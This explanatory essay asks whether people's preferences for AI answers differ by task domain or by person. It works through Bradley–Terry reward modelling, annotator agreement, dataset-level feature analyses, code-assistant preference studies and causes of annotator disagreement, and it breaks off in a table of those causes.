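# Do human preferences differ between task domains, and should reward models be specialised by domain or by person?

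## What does it mean for preferences to differ between domains?

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, partly on people's preferences. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the one they prefer. The developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, a second model that scores answers, and then train the language model to write answers that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

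A single reward model scores responses for everyone, even though people disagree about which responses are better. Most research on this problem fits reward models to individual annotators (the paid raters or users who supply the choices) or to groups of them. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) sorted the annotators of one dataset into two clusters by preference, trained a reward model for each cluster, and suggested reward models for "different domains and use cases" as a possible next step. Their data covered only the summarising of Reddit posts, so they don't show whether the same annotators would have different preferences when judging code or advice about a lease.

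Do preferences change with the task, and should developers divide their reward models by task, by person or by both? This question has several parts that are easy to confuse, and separating them takes a little algebra.

### From choices to scores

The raw material is the preference pair: one prompt, two candidate answers A and B, and a label for the answer that the annotator preferred. To turn labels into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

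P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A, and the probability that a person picks A depends only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of 0 means a 50% chance that a person picks A, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the labels people gave more probable. The push from each pair equals the probability the model had given to the wrong outcome, which is 0.12 if the model favoured the chosen answer at 88% and 0.88 if it favoured the rejected answer at 88%. A neural network computes the scores from the prompt and the answer, so a push on one pair also changes the scores of similar answers, which is how a reward model can score answers that no annotator has read.

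The formula has no term for the annotator. Suppose 100 people compare the same two answers and 60 of them choose A. Their 60 labels push the gap up and the other 40 push it down, and the two balance where σ(gap) = 0.6, at a gap of about 0.41. The modelled probability is therefore the average opinion of the population. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) states this formally. But the gap is the same whether 60 people always choose A and 40 always choose B, or all 100 choose A six times in ten, so we cannot tell a stable difference between people from random error in pooled labels.

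Barreto and colleagues take a subjective question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. A system that always gives the majority's answer fails the 49% every time, while one that gives each answer in proportion to its support fails everyone about half the time. RLHF tends towards the majority's answer because its second stage of training magnifies small gaps in reward. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), training on the standard objective ideally multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(k·r) and rescales the results, where r is the answer's reward and k sets how much weight training gives the reward. A 51–49 split gives a reward gap of only 0.04, but with k at 50, that gap multiplies the odds of the majority's answer by about seven.

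With three or more answers, pooling also amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks answers by their average share of the vote against the alternatives. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this for pooled training with unlimited data and a free choice of score for every answer. If three people rank the answers A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, then A beats both B and C by three votes to two. But a Bradley–Terry model fitted to all the votes puts B first, because everyone prefers B to C, which raises B's average share to 70%, compared with 60% for A. Many developers instead take a majority vote on each pair before training. As Halpern and colleagues note, answers are then ranked by the number of majority contests they win (the Copeland rule), so A comes first.

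Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model. Their main example is the annotator's identity. They imagine a college admissions assistant whose customers come mostly from well-off families. Most of these customers say they don't want to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to leave it out. As a result, a poorer applicant may not hear about aid they need to afford college.

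A pooled model may not give similar scores to two answers that people are split between, although the averaging argument implies that it should. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, trained reward models on two datasets with several labels per pair. The models favoured one answer about as firmly when annotators were split as when they agreed, even when every individual label was used in training.

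### Where one domain ends

A domain is a kind of subject or task, such as coding, creative writing or health advice. A use case is the setting in which somebody does the task. Code completion in an editor and a chat about code are two use cases in the same domain. A programmer who wants three lines of code and no commentary in the editor may well want the reasoning spelled out in the chat.

The borders between domains are conventions, and language researchers have used the word "domain" for decades without agreeing on what it covers. *What to do about non-standard (or non-canonical) language in NLP* (2016) calls it an overloaded term, while *Domain Adaptation and Multi-Domain Adaptation for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) divides it into a text's source, topic and genre. *Can Humans Identify Domains?* (Barrett, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people can recognise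 such categories. Twelve annotators labelled texts from a corpus of 11 known genres, with three annotators per text. When they were shown five sentences, the majority named the right genre 81% of the time. But agreement among the annotators, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.66 for genre and 0.52 for ten broad subjects.

Schemes for sorting chatbot requests differ in the same way. *ShareChat* (2025) has seven categories, including technical help, writing and self-expression. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026) has 25 categories in seven groups and needs rules for doubtful cases. For example, a question about a concept in Python counts as programming, but a question about what to study to become a data scientist counts as skill learning. The scheme in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) separates what the user wants done from what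 the request is about, and one conversation can fall into several categories.

Any finding about domains depends on how the domains are defined. If "writing" includes both cover letters and poems, and people like their cover letters plain and their poems ornate, an average over the category will show no strong preference for either style. Two annotators with identical tastes will also appear to disagree if one judged letters and the other poems. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) avoids this problem by placing each prompt on three continuous scales instead of in a category. The scales are the directions in a numerical representation of the prompt's text that best predict how winning answers differ from losing ones. Most studies still use labels because a position on such a scale can't be explained in plain words.

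### Splitting a taste into parts

Take one feature of an answer, say its length, and let w be the weight a person puts on it: positive if longer answers appeal to that person, negative if shorter ones do. For person u in domain d, write

w(u,d) = μ + α(d) + β(u) + γ(u,d)

The first term, μ, is the average weight over all people and domains. The domain shift α(d) is the average weight in domain d minus μ. The personal term β(u) is a lean that person u has in every domain. The remainder, γ(u,d), is the person-by-domain interaction, the part of person u's taste in domain d that can't be worked out from the person's general lean and the domain's average. The split is unique because α averages to zero over domains, β over people, and γ over both.

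A choice then follows the Bradley–Terry formula, where the score gap is w(u,d) times the difference in length. Suppose μ is 0.2, the shift for code is −0.7, Ana's general lean is 0.3 and her interaction with code is −0.4. These add up to a weight of −0.6 on length in code. When two code answers differ by one unit of length, she therefore picks the longer one 35% of the time, and those choices are label noise.

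"Preferences differ by domain" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. It can mean that the average person wants something different in code than in advice, which is a claim about α. It can mean that people differ from one another more in advice than in code, which is a claim about the spread of β + γ among people within each domain. Since β is the same in every domain, that spread can differ between domains only because of γ. Or it can mean that a person's taste in code poorly predicts their taste in advice, which is a claim that γ is large relative to β.

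The formula describes weights on features rather than overall ratings because only a change in what people reward can alter their choices between answers. *PRISM-X* (2026), a set of experiments on personalised training, models ratings from 0 to 100 with an effect for each of four domains and a further term for each participant. This model does use an α and a β, but the participant's term captures how generously that person rates. In a preference pair, generosity raises the scores of both answers equally, so the gap between them stays the same. The same applies to a domain in which all answers get high marks.

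Fradkin and colleagues come closer to the formula. They used 115,396 votes from Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models, to estimate each feature's average weight, how that weight shifts with the prompt, and how much it varies between users. For length, the average weight is 0.39, so an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival wins 60% of the time, other things equal. Moving one standard deviation along one of the three prompt scales raises that to 66%. The weight on length has a standard deviation of 0.30 between users, so 9% of them prefer shorter answers. For tables, the average weight is only 0.16 and the standard deviation is 0.78, so 42% of users would rather have no table.

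The paper's model has no γ and assumes that a user's deviation is the same on every prompt. The estimates also treat each vote as if it came from a new person, so they cannot separate lasting tastes from passing ones, as the paper acknowledges. The measured differences between users therefore combine β, γ and passing tastes. This affects the main result, which is about routing, or choosing which of ten language models should answer. In simulated comparisons against always using the best single model, a router that uses only the prompt wins 54% of the time, one that assigns each user a single model for everything wins 55%, and one that uses information about both the prompt and the user wins 65%. The simulation gives each user the same tastes on every prompt. If part of the measured spread is really γ, the corresponding part of the gain would not carry over when a real user moves from code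 to advice.

Weights estimated from people's choices can only be measured relative to the noise in those choices. Annotators who skim code answers and make half their choices at random will appear to care less about every feature of code, whatever their tastes. It is therefore safer to compare the signs or ranking of weights between domains than their sizes.

### Four people, two domains

A small example shows how the terms differ. Four people choose between a short and a long answer, once in code and once in advice, with no noise in their choices. In scenario A, all four want short code and long advice. In B, two people want short answers in both domains and two want long answers in both. In C, two people want short code and long advice, and the other two want the reverse. In D, all four want short code, but two want short advice and two want long advice. The table gives the best accuracy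 a model can reach, depending on the information it has.

| Scenario | Neither | Domain only | Person only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: everyone's taste shifts with the domain | 50% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| B: each person has one taste throughout | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| C: the two camps swap sides between domains | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| D: agreement in code, a split in advice | 75% | 75% | 75% | 100% |

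Scenario A contains only α and scenario B only β, so the matching kind of specialisation solves each completely. Scenario C contains only γ. Its length preferences cancel out when averaged over people in either domain, or over domains for any one person, so anyone who looked only at these averages would conclude that length does not matter to anybody.

Scenario D is probably the most realistic. A model given neither the domain nor the person can be right in six cases out of eight by always answering "short". Adding either one alone does not improve its accuracy, but adding both raises it by 25 percentage points. A developer who tried each kind of specialisation separately would therefore find no gain and might drop the idea.

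The pattern in D also doesn't prove that anyone's taste interacts with the domain. Suppose two people have a weight on length of −4 in code and −1 in advice, and the other two have −2 in code and +1 in advice. All four choose short code and they split on advice, just as in D, yet the two camps are exactly two units apart in both domains, so γ is zero. They agree on code because the domain shift there is larger than the personal differences. Labels can therefore be unanimous even when tastes differ widely. With noisy votes the difference would show faintly, since people with a weight of −2 would occasionally vote for the longer answer and people with a weight of −4 hardly ever would. But no sum of a domain term and a personal term can reproduce scenario C.

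Published methods often leave out the term that C depends on. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) splits each user's weights into a population part and a personal deviation, which correspond to μ and β, with no domain term. It found that the personal part gave no reliable gain in prediction on two real datasets. At face value this is evidence against β, but tastes that reverse between domains could also have averaged out. The method can still capture some of these reversals, because its features depend on the prompt as well as the answer. The same is true of the method of Barreto and colleagues, which scores an answer for person h as φ(prompt, answer) · w_h, a list of features times that person's weights. In principle, one feature could be "short, when the prompt is about code", and a fixed personal weight on it would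 be an interaction between person and domain. It is unclear whether training finds such features from a few dozen labels per person.

### Measuring agreement

Studies of disagreement seldom estimate weights. They report inter-annotator agreement, how often different people give the same label to the same pair, and the simplest version is a percentage. The trouble with a percentage is that people who label at random also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

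κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives an example of two obstetricians who classify 20 fetal heart traces. They agree that 6 are abnormal and 11 are normal, and they differ on 3, so they agree on 85%. One obstetrician labels 30% of the traces abnormal and the other 45%. If each had labelled at random at those rates, they would have agreed on 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 52% of the traces on average. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.69.

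Kappa is usually easier to calculate for preference pairs. If the two answers are shown in random order and ties are not allowed, chance agreement is close to 50%, so kappa is about twice the agreement rate minus one. Two annotators who agree on 75% of pairs therefore have a kappa of about 0.5. Real preference data tend to fall below that. Zhang and colleagues report 0.27 and 0.39 for their two datasets, using a version of kappa that gives more weight to large disagreements.

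Kappa can differ between domains even when people agree equally often. Suppose two people label answers as acceptable or not, each accepts 90%, and they agree on 85%. They agree as often as the obstetricians did, but the answers are more alike, so chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% and kappa drops to 0.17. Vanbelle and colleagues point out that kappa can come close to zero in such uniform material despite high agreement. A low kappa in one domain and a high one in another may therefore reflect differences in the answers rather than the people, so it helps to have the percentage agreement as well.

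Even a perfect measure of agreement shows only how much people differ within a domain. In both scenario B and scenario C, two of the six possible pairs among the four people agree about code, and two of the six agree about advice. Yet a personalised reward model would be right every time in B and half the time in C. A study has to follow the same people across several domains to tell the two scenarios apart.

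The study also has to collect each person's labels on the same items twice. Disagreement between people reflects both differences in taste and noise, whereas a person's disagreement with their own earlier label reflects noise and possibly a change of mind. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) uses data in which the same people answered the same questions on two occasions. It counts only what the two occasions share as stable, which lets it divide the variation into the person's general lean, their reaction to the particular question, and noise. The same design, with domains in place of questions, would estimate β and γ separately. With only one label per person per pair, γ is hard to distinguish from noise.

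### What the prompt gives away

A reward model that takes only the prompt and the answer can usually infer the domain. A prompt that contains an error message is about code, and a request for a sonnet is creative writing. One network, trained on everybody's pairs from every domain, can learn to reward brevity in answers about code and ornament in sonnets. In the notation above, an ordinary pooled reward model can already represent μ + α(d), but it must average over β and γ because its input doesn't identify the person asking. The "domain only" column of the table is roughly what such a model can achieve if training goes well.

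The arguments for specialising by person and by domain are quite different. A personalised reward model has information about the user that a pooled one lacks. If people disagree, neither more anonymous labels nor a larger network can replace that information. Barreto and colleagues show with a short inequality that choosing an answer after learning who the user is does at least as well, on average, as choosing it before. A domain-specialised reward model usually has no extra information, so even strong evidence that preferences differ between domains does not by itself show that each domain needs a separate model.

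The distinction is not perfectly sharp. A prompt can reveal the domain but not the use case. For example, the same half-finished function may reach the model from an editor or a chat window. Labelling instructions can also be missing from the prompt. Siththaranjan and colleagues discuss an Anthropic dataset in which some annotators were told to prefer the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. A model trained on the mixture has no input showing which instruction applied. Developers can add such facts to the prompt. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) pursues this remedy, but it also found that current models often ignore or confuse the added context. Prompts also sometimes reveal something about the person, through a long chat history or a remark like "I'm a nurse".

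Where the prompt makes the domain clear, the case for separate domain models has to rest on data, capacity or interference between tasks. The data argument is that a single model will learn a rare domain poorly: if one pair in a hundred concerns contract law, training will mostly fit the other ninety-nine. But a separate model for contract law would have only that one per cent to learn from, and would lose whatever it could have learned about clear writing from the other domains. Capacity matters because a small network may be unable to learn the standards of twenty domains at once, though a larger one may do so easily. Interference arises because the domains share parameters, so training on chat pairs that favour headings and bullet points can also raise the scores of code comments that use them.

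All of these claims are about how training goes, and experiments can settle them. Some pooled models clearly do pick up domains from preference pairs alone. In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026), parts of a single reward model came to specialise in things like maths problems. A fair test of specialisation would compare a domain model with a pooled model of the same size whose training data includes the same domain pairs. If the domain model has also had more or better labels for its domain, it may win only because of those labels.

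## Do people want different things from an AI in different domains?

Measuring the domain shift, α(d), means comparing what people reward on average in different settings. Researchers have published preference pairs from many settings, so one could estimate the average weights in each. Choosing the features is difficult because a study that measures only length and politeness can't detect shifts in anything else.

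### Letting the data choose the features

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, drew the features from the preference pairs themselves. Their method, WIMHF, first uses an embedding model to turn each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers representing its meaning. Subtracting one answer's list from the other's captures how the two differ, but in a form people can't read. A small network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to compress this difference into 32 numbers and rebuild it from them. Only about four of the 32 can be non-zero for any one pair, so the network rebuilds the differences most accurately when each number represents a contrast that recurs across pairs, such as one answer refusing and the other complying. The sign of the number shows which answer has more of the feature.

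To name the 32 features, Movva and colleagues showed GPT-5 five pairs of answers in which a feature was strong and asked for a short description of the contrast. They repeated this with other pairs until they had five candidate descriptions for the feature. GPT-5 mini then marked which answer fitted each description better in 300 further pairs, and they kept the description whose marks followed the feature most closely. They dropped any feature that no description fitted, which left about 20 of the 32 in a typical dataset. The labels are still rough, with an average correlation of only 0.33 between the marks and the feature.

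Finally, a logistic regression relates each feature to people's choices:

P(A wins) = σ(a + b·z + c·ℓ)

Here z is the value of the feature, ℓ is the difference in word count, and a, b and c are numbers fitted to the data. Long answers win in many datasets and also tend to have more headings, examples and caveats, so without the length term all three would look popular.

To make b easier to interpret, Movva and colleagues convert it into the difference between A's win rate when A has more of the feature than B and its win rate when A has less. Because the order of the answers is random, a difference of +20 percentage points means that the answer with more of the feature wins about 60% of the time. All the effects below are on this scale. They are correlations, so people may have liked something that usually accompanies a feature rather than the feature itself.

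The features capture a good part of what decides people's choices. The 32 features predict those choices with an average AUC of 0.67, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. A reward model trained on the same pairs reaches 0.77. In one dataset, annotators also wrote down their reasons, and 60% of these matched at least one of the roughly four features active in the pair, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

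### The same feature in five datasets

Each dataset gets its own autoencoder, so the features differ from one dataset to the next. For a direct comparison, Movva and colleagues chose twelve general features and had GPT-5 mini mark which answer showed more of each, in 10,000 random pairs per dataset. They did this for five datasets:

- Arena, the public voting site.
- Reddit, where the "answers" are comments and the labels come from upvotes.
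- HH-RLHF, the Anthropic data in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness.
- PRISM, in which a demographically diverse group of people discussed mostly contentious subjects with language models.
- Community Alignment, in which annotators chose among four answers written to reflect different values.

People favoured direct, concrete answers in every dataset, but several other features helped an answer in some datasets and hurt it in others. Flippant jokes helped on Reddit and Arena but hurt in HH-RLHF. A critical stance that dwells on harms won votes on Reddit but lost them in Community Alignment. Arena's voters strongly favoured an informal tone, while PRISM's participants disliked it, and this dislike was the largest of the twelve effects.

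The table shows features that WIMHF found separately in each dataset and how much each one changes the win rate, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Raises the win rate | Lowers the win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | headings, lists and bold text (+19) | refusing the request (−31); cautious, noncommittal framing (−21) |
| Reddit | concise, direct advice (+31); anecdotes or encouragement in place of guidance (+10); slang (+7) | a brief reply without substance (−12) |
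| HH-RLHF | a neutral tone without profanity (+14); advice in place of a clarifying question (+7) | dodging the question (−14); going along with violent or illegal requests (−14) |
| PRISM | an informative answer in place of a refusal or brief acknowledgement (+44); a neutral, formal tone (+9) | declining to give an opinion on a controversy (−14); definitive opinions (−8) |
| Community Alignment | direct, practical suggestions (+36) | prose in place of lists (−48); talk of sustainability (−34) |

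The biggest effects mostly concern whether the answer accomplishes the task, and people seem to agree on that in every domain. Tone has smaller effects. For example, a 7-point gain for slang on Reddit means the slangier of two comments wins about 53 or 54 times in 100.

Refusals are an exception, because their effects on preferences are large and differ in direction between datasets. Arena's voters strongly disfavour refusals, often preferring sexual or toxic content that they had asked for, whereas HH-RLHF's annotators prefer a refusal when the request is violent or illegal. Reward models learn these preferences. Movva and colleagues trained one on Arena's votes, and it scored 8.9% on the safety questions of a standard benchmark, where guessing would score 25%. After they reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, the score rose to 46.2%, and the model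 did about as well as before on everything else.

### What else changes with the dataset

The five datasets differ in much more than their subject matter, so comparing them doesn't establish that people want jokes in some domains and seriousness in others.

Arena and Reddit, the two datasets in which people favoured jokes, come from people who visited a public website for their own reasons, while the other three come from annotators who were following instructions. The difference in taste therefore matches the judges' situation at least as well as it matches the subject. On Reddit, most votes also come from people who didn't ask the question, so a joke may score well without helping the person who did.

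How developers produced the answers also matters, because people can only express a preference about something that varies. Annotators in PRISM and Community Alignment were both told to start conversations about values, yet WIMHF found quite different features in the two datasets. PRISM drew its answers from 21 language models, which differed in tone and in whether they would discuss abortion at all. Community Alignment used a single model and prompted it to produce answers with diverse values, so its answers differ in content but hardly in style.

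The sustainability result is easy to misread. The 34-point drop probably reflects annotators' dislike of irrelevant content rather than hostility to environmental concerns, since 75% of Community Alignment's annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs, they found that responses mentioned sustainability when nobody had asked about it. For example, one person wanted outfit ideas for a formal event and got a suggestion to rent or buy second-hand. A reward model trained on these pairs could still learn to mark down sustainability in an answer about insulating a house, where it would be relevant.

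Effect sizes aren't comparable across datasets, because the pairs were selected differently. For PRISM, Movva and colleagues used only the best- and worst-ranked of four answers, and for Reddit they used only pairs in which the winner had at least twice as many upvotes as the loser. Both choices remove close contests and so tend to enlarge the effects. Arena's pairs had no such filter. A change of sign between datasets is therefore better evidence that preferences differ than a change of size.

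Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems, for the good reason that embeddings are a poor way to tell whether an answer is right. This is still the most serious limitation for the question about domains, because it excludes the ones where we would most expect people to want something different.

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) partly checks this with a simpler method. A language model marks which of two answers shows more of a listed trait, and the paper measures how well those marks agree with people's choices. The score multiplies Cohen's kappa by the share of pairs in which the trait differs, so it runs from −1 to 1. Arena's voters most favoured structured formatting (0.17) and verbosity (0.16). Like them, PRISM's participants favoured verbose, confident and correct answers, but they preferred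 politer and less casual language. The difference in tone between the two datasets therefore appears with both methods, although the confounds are the same.

Findeis and colleagues also analysed the MultiPref dataset, which helps with one of those confounds. Two experts and two non-experts labelled every pair, so both groups judged the same prompts and answers. They rewarded the same traits, but to different degrees. Verbosity, for example, scored 0.30 and 0.32 for the experts and 0.37 for the non-experts. So a difference in expertise alone doesn't seem to reverse the average preference. But experts and non-experts who label the same data are much more alike than a paid annotator and a Reddit user.

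Together, the comparisons show that the average preference depends on context, but we can't tell from them how much of that is due to the domain.

### Different prompts on one platform

A better test would hold the platform fixed and vary only the prompt. Movva and colleagues ran a rough version. They added terms to a prediction model so that the value of an answer's features could depend on the prompt, and the average AUC rose from 0.717 to 0.726. The gain would probably be larger if people's average tastes changed drastically between subjective questions within a dataset, though such simple terms could miss much of the change. The gain was larger in HH-RLHF, from 0.647 to 0.674, which is plausible because compliance is good on most of its prompts but bad on dangerous ones.

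Arena allows a cleaner test because it uses the same interface and voting rule for every prompt and assigns the two models at random. In the estimates by Fradkin and colleagues described earlier, the average weight on length rises along one of their three prompt scales. The weight on accuracy falls along another, whose high end has prompts for which long, heavily formatted answers win. One standard deviation up that scale, the weight on accuracy is only 0.58 times what it is for an average prompt. Other things equal, a response that an AI judge scored 3 out of 10 for accuracy would lose to a perfectly accurate one about 79% of the time on an average prompt, and about 68% of the time on a prompt one standard deviation up.

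These shifts do change the strength of a preference, but they seldom reverse it. The average weight on length is 0.39, and it changes by roughly 0.27 for each standard deviation along the relevant scale. The average user would therefore prefer the shorter answer only on prompts more than about one and a half standard deviations below the mean, which is about one prompt in fourteen if the scale is roughly bell-shaped.

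People on Arena write their own prompts, so those who ask about code may differ from those who ask for poems, and a difference in taste between the two groups would look the same as a difference between domains. Fradkin and colleagues assume that users' tastes are unrelated to their prompts. A second problem is that a language model produced the accuracy scores. Those scores will contain more error on prompts where accuracy is hard to judge, so accuracy will seem to matter less there than it does.

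### Three settings for code

WIMHF's comparison left out code, which is a useful case because people ask for it in very different ways. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) covers three settings, with about 500 preference pairs from each. In code completion, the editor proposes the next lines while the developer types. In instructed editing, the developer highlights some code and describes a change. In coding chat, the developer writes a message and receives a reply that mixes code with explanation.

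TRACE is a framework for finding out where LLM judges go wrong. An LLM judge is a language model that picks the better of two answers, as a cheap substitute for a human annotator. TRACE first builds a list of ten criteria for each setting. GPT-4o reads batches of answer pairs and proposes ways in which the answers differ, three engineers write down why they prefer one answer in 30 further pairs, and a language model merges the two sets into the final list. GPT-5.1 then scores every pair on every criterion, recording either which answer does better or a tie. It scores each pair twice, swapping the order of the answers, and a score that changes with the order counts as a tie.

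TRACE then fits one logistic regression to the developers' choices and another to each judge's choices, using the same scores. The difference between a judge's weight on a criterion and the developers' weight shows whether the judge cares too much or too little about it. Across 13 judges, Mittal and colleagues found eight criteria on which the judges as a group differed significantly from developers. Their discussion concentrates on these:

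- In completion, judges put too much weight on whether the code matches the expected logic and too little on whether it is explicit and clear. In one example, two completions began a function that analyses stock prices. The developer chose the one that spelled out the starting case, but five of eight judges preferred the more minimal version.
- In editing, judges again gave too little weight to explicit, clear code. They seem to check whether the edit carries out the request, while developers also want the result to be readable.
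- In chat, judges gave too much weight to explanation and too little to solutions that fit the particular problem.

Mittal and colleagues conclude that what counts as good code depends on the setting. That may well be right, but TRACE's results support it only indirectly, because the published figures are gaps between judges and developers. A gap that appears in chat but not in editing could mean that developers want something different in chat, or that the judges, who received different instructions in each setting, behave differently there. Showing a shift in what developers want would require comparing the developers' own weights on the same criteria across settings.

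The criteria aren't the same, though, because TRACE builds a separate list for each setting. Mittal and colleagues grouped them into 16 themes. Six, including conciseness, correctness and clarity, occur in all three settings. Four occur in only one; consistent syntax, for example, occurs only in completion. These differences could reflect what developers care about, but they must also reflect the material being compared. The median chat answer is about 50 times as long as the median completion. Two competing completions typically differ by five lines, which leaves little room for a creative, domain-aware solution, while two chat answers typically differ by 123 lines of code.

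Some of the individual gaps are also probably due to chance. TRACE makes 390 comparisons (13 judges on 30 criteria), and 35 of them were significant. At the usual 5% threshold, about 20 would be significant even if no judge differed from the developers. The evidence is particularly mixed in editing, where two judges put significantly too little weight on clarity and a third put significantly too much. The pooled results are more reliable because they combine all the judges, but 500 pairs per setting is still a small sample for estimating ten weights.

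How well the judges predicted developers' choices also varied by setting:

| | Completion | Editing | Coding chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best LLM judge, counting only choices that survived swapping the answers | 68.1% | 56.1% | 67.4% |
| Best reward model | 60.8% | 47.0% | 53.4% |
| Majority of human annotators | 83.3% | 66.7% | 70.0% |

The judges and reward models are from 2025 or earlier, and the two reward models are small. With 500 pairs, neither reward model did detectably better than chance in editing or chat. The human figures come from only 30 pairs per setting, too few to show that developers' preferences are more predictable in completion. Human judgements matched the original user's on 25 pairs in completion, 20 in editing and 21 in chat. The 95% intervals for completion (about 66% to 93%) and editing (about 49% to 81%) overlap.

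The completion data also went through a filter that the others did not. Mittal and colleagues kept only cases in which the developer accepted the second of the two suggestions, since many people accept the first without reading the second. This was sensible, but the remaining choices are unusually deliberate, and other people may find them easier to predict.

### Rankings in the editor and in chat

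The completion pairs come from an editor extension that Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Copilot Arena*. The extension shows a developer two suggestions, one above the other, and records which one the developer accepts. In three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes on ten language models. They were doing their own work at the time, which makes the votes more realistic than most.

The models' rankings in the editor only loosely matched their rankings in coding chat. We would expect a closer match if code were a single domain with a single set of preferences. Copilot Arena's ranking had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the coding votes on Chatbot Arena (now called Arena) and 0.48 with its votes on all subjects. The rankings were thus a little closer when both covered coding, but with at most ten models, the difference could easily be chance.

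Chi and colleagues also split the votes cast within the editor in four ways and counted how many of the 45 pairs of models had a win rate that changed by more than 16.6 percentage points. The win rate changed that much for 14 pairs between web development tasks (frontend and backend) and algorithm design, for eight between long and short contexts, for seven between filling a gap in existing code and continuing from the end, and for three between Python and all other programming languages. The kind of task seems to matter much more than the language, even though language is an obvious way to divide code into domains.

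Chance accounts for some of this pattern. Algorithm design makes up 18% of the data, or about 46 votes per pair of models if the votes were evenly spread. A win rate from that many votes has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The comparison by language uses all the votes, so its win rates are less noisy and fewer of them would cross the threshold by chance.

A deeper problem with using rankings to study preferences is that a model can rank lower in one domain either because people want something different there or because the model is worse at the task. Suppose developers want code that runs, whatever the task, and one model was trained mostly on competition problems. It will do well on algorithms and badly on web pages, even though developers want the same thing from both. Chi and colleagues themselves suggest that some models were trained on too many competition-style problems.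 In the notation used here, the features of the answers differ between domains, but the weights may be the same.

### Domain or use case?

An experiment on politeness comes closer to isolating the effect of purpose. In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025), evaluators saw a communicative goal and chose between a reply written for that goal and one written for a different goal. They preferred the matching reply 15.9% above baseline when people had written the replies, and 25.0% above baseline when language models had. The stated goal changed which reply evaluators preferred, and a subject label would not reveal that goal.

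This is a reason to analyse preferences by use case rather than by domain. The use case also gives some indication of where the answer will appear and how much of it the person can take in. These seem likely to matter more than the subject does to how people weigh length, explanation and formatting.

The evidence that preferences depend on use case is suggestive at best. Code completion and chat differ in their users, models and answer lengths as well as their purpose, so any of these could explain a difference in preferences. The task is also still relevant, since the largest differences in Copilot Arena appeared between tasks within a single use case. A direct test would show the same developers the same pairs of answers to the same request, sometimes in an editor and sometimes in a chat window, and compare how much weight they give to each quality of an answer.

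If that test found a shift, the shift would matter more for reward models than one between subjects, because the prompt usually shows the subject but often doesn't show the setting.

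## Do people disagree more in some domains than in others?

Two domains can have the same average preference even if people agree closely in one and split evenly in the other. Some evidence supports the usual guess that people agree about code, which either runs or doesn't, and disagree about stories and contested subjects. But agreement figures also depend on which pairs of answers people compared and which labels the publishers kept, and these can matter more than the domain.

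### What annotators disagree about

Zhang and colleagues' reward models were as decisive about pairs that split annotators as about unanimous ones. They also studied why annotators disagreed, using two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two experts compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. The experts had a graduate degree in the relevant domain, according to *ResponseRank* (2025). In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each answer for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the difference between a person's scores for the two answers in a pair counts as that person's preference.

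The paper defines preferences as diverging when annotators disagree about which answer is better and at least one of them has more than a slight preference. By this definition, preferences diverge in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's. By a stricter definition, which requires strong preferences for opposite answers, the figures are 11% for MultiPref and 15% for HelpSteer2, so even which of two datasets shows more disagreement depends on the threshold.

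Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers then independently labelled 50 more pairs from each dataset and agreed moderately well, with a kappa of just under 0.6. The table gives the share of diverging pairs with each cause. A pair can have several causes, so the percentages in each dataset's column add up to more than 100%. The last column lists the domains where each cause seems most likely, but the paper did not measure this.

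| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Where it seems likeliest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% | anywhere |
| Format | 20% | 32% | anywhere, especially explanations |
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% | anywhere |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | creative writing |
| Complexity of the explanation | 10% | 10% | science and technical subjects |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% | dangerous or offensive requests |
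| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% | dangerous or offensive requests |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% | dangerous or offensive requests |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% | unclear or unusual requests |
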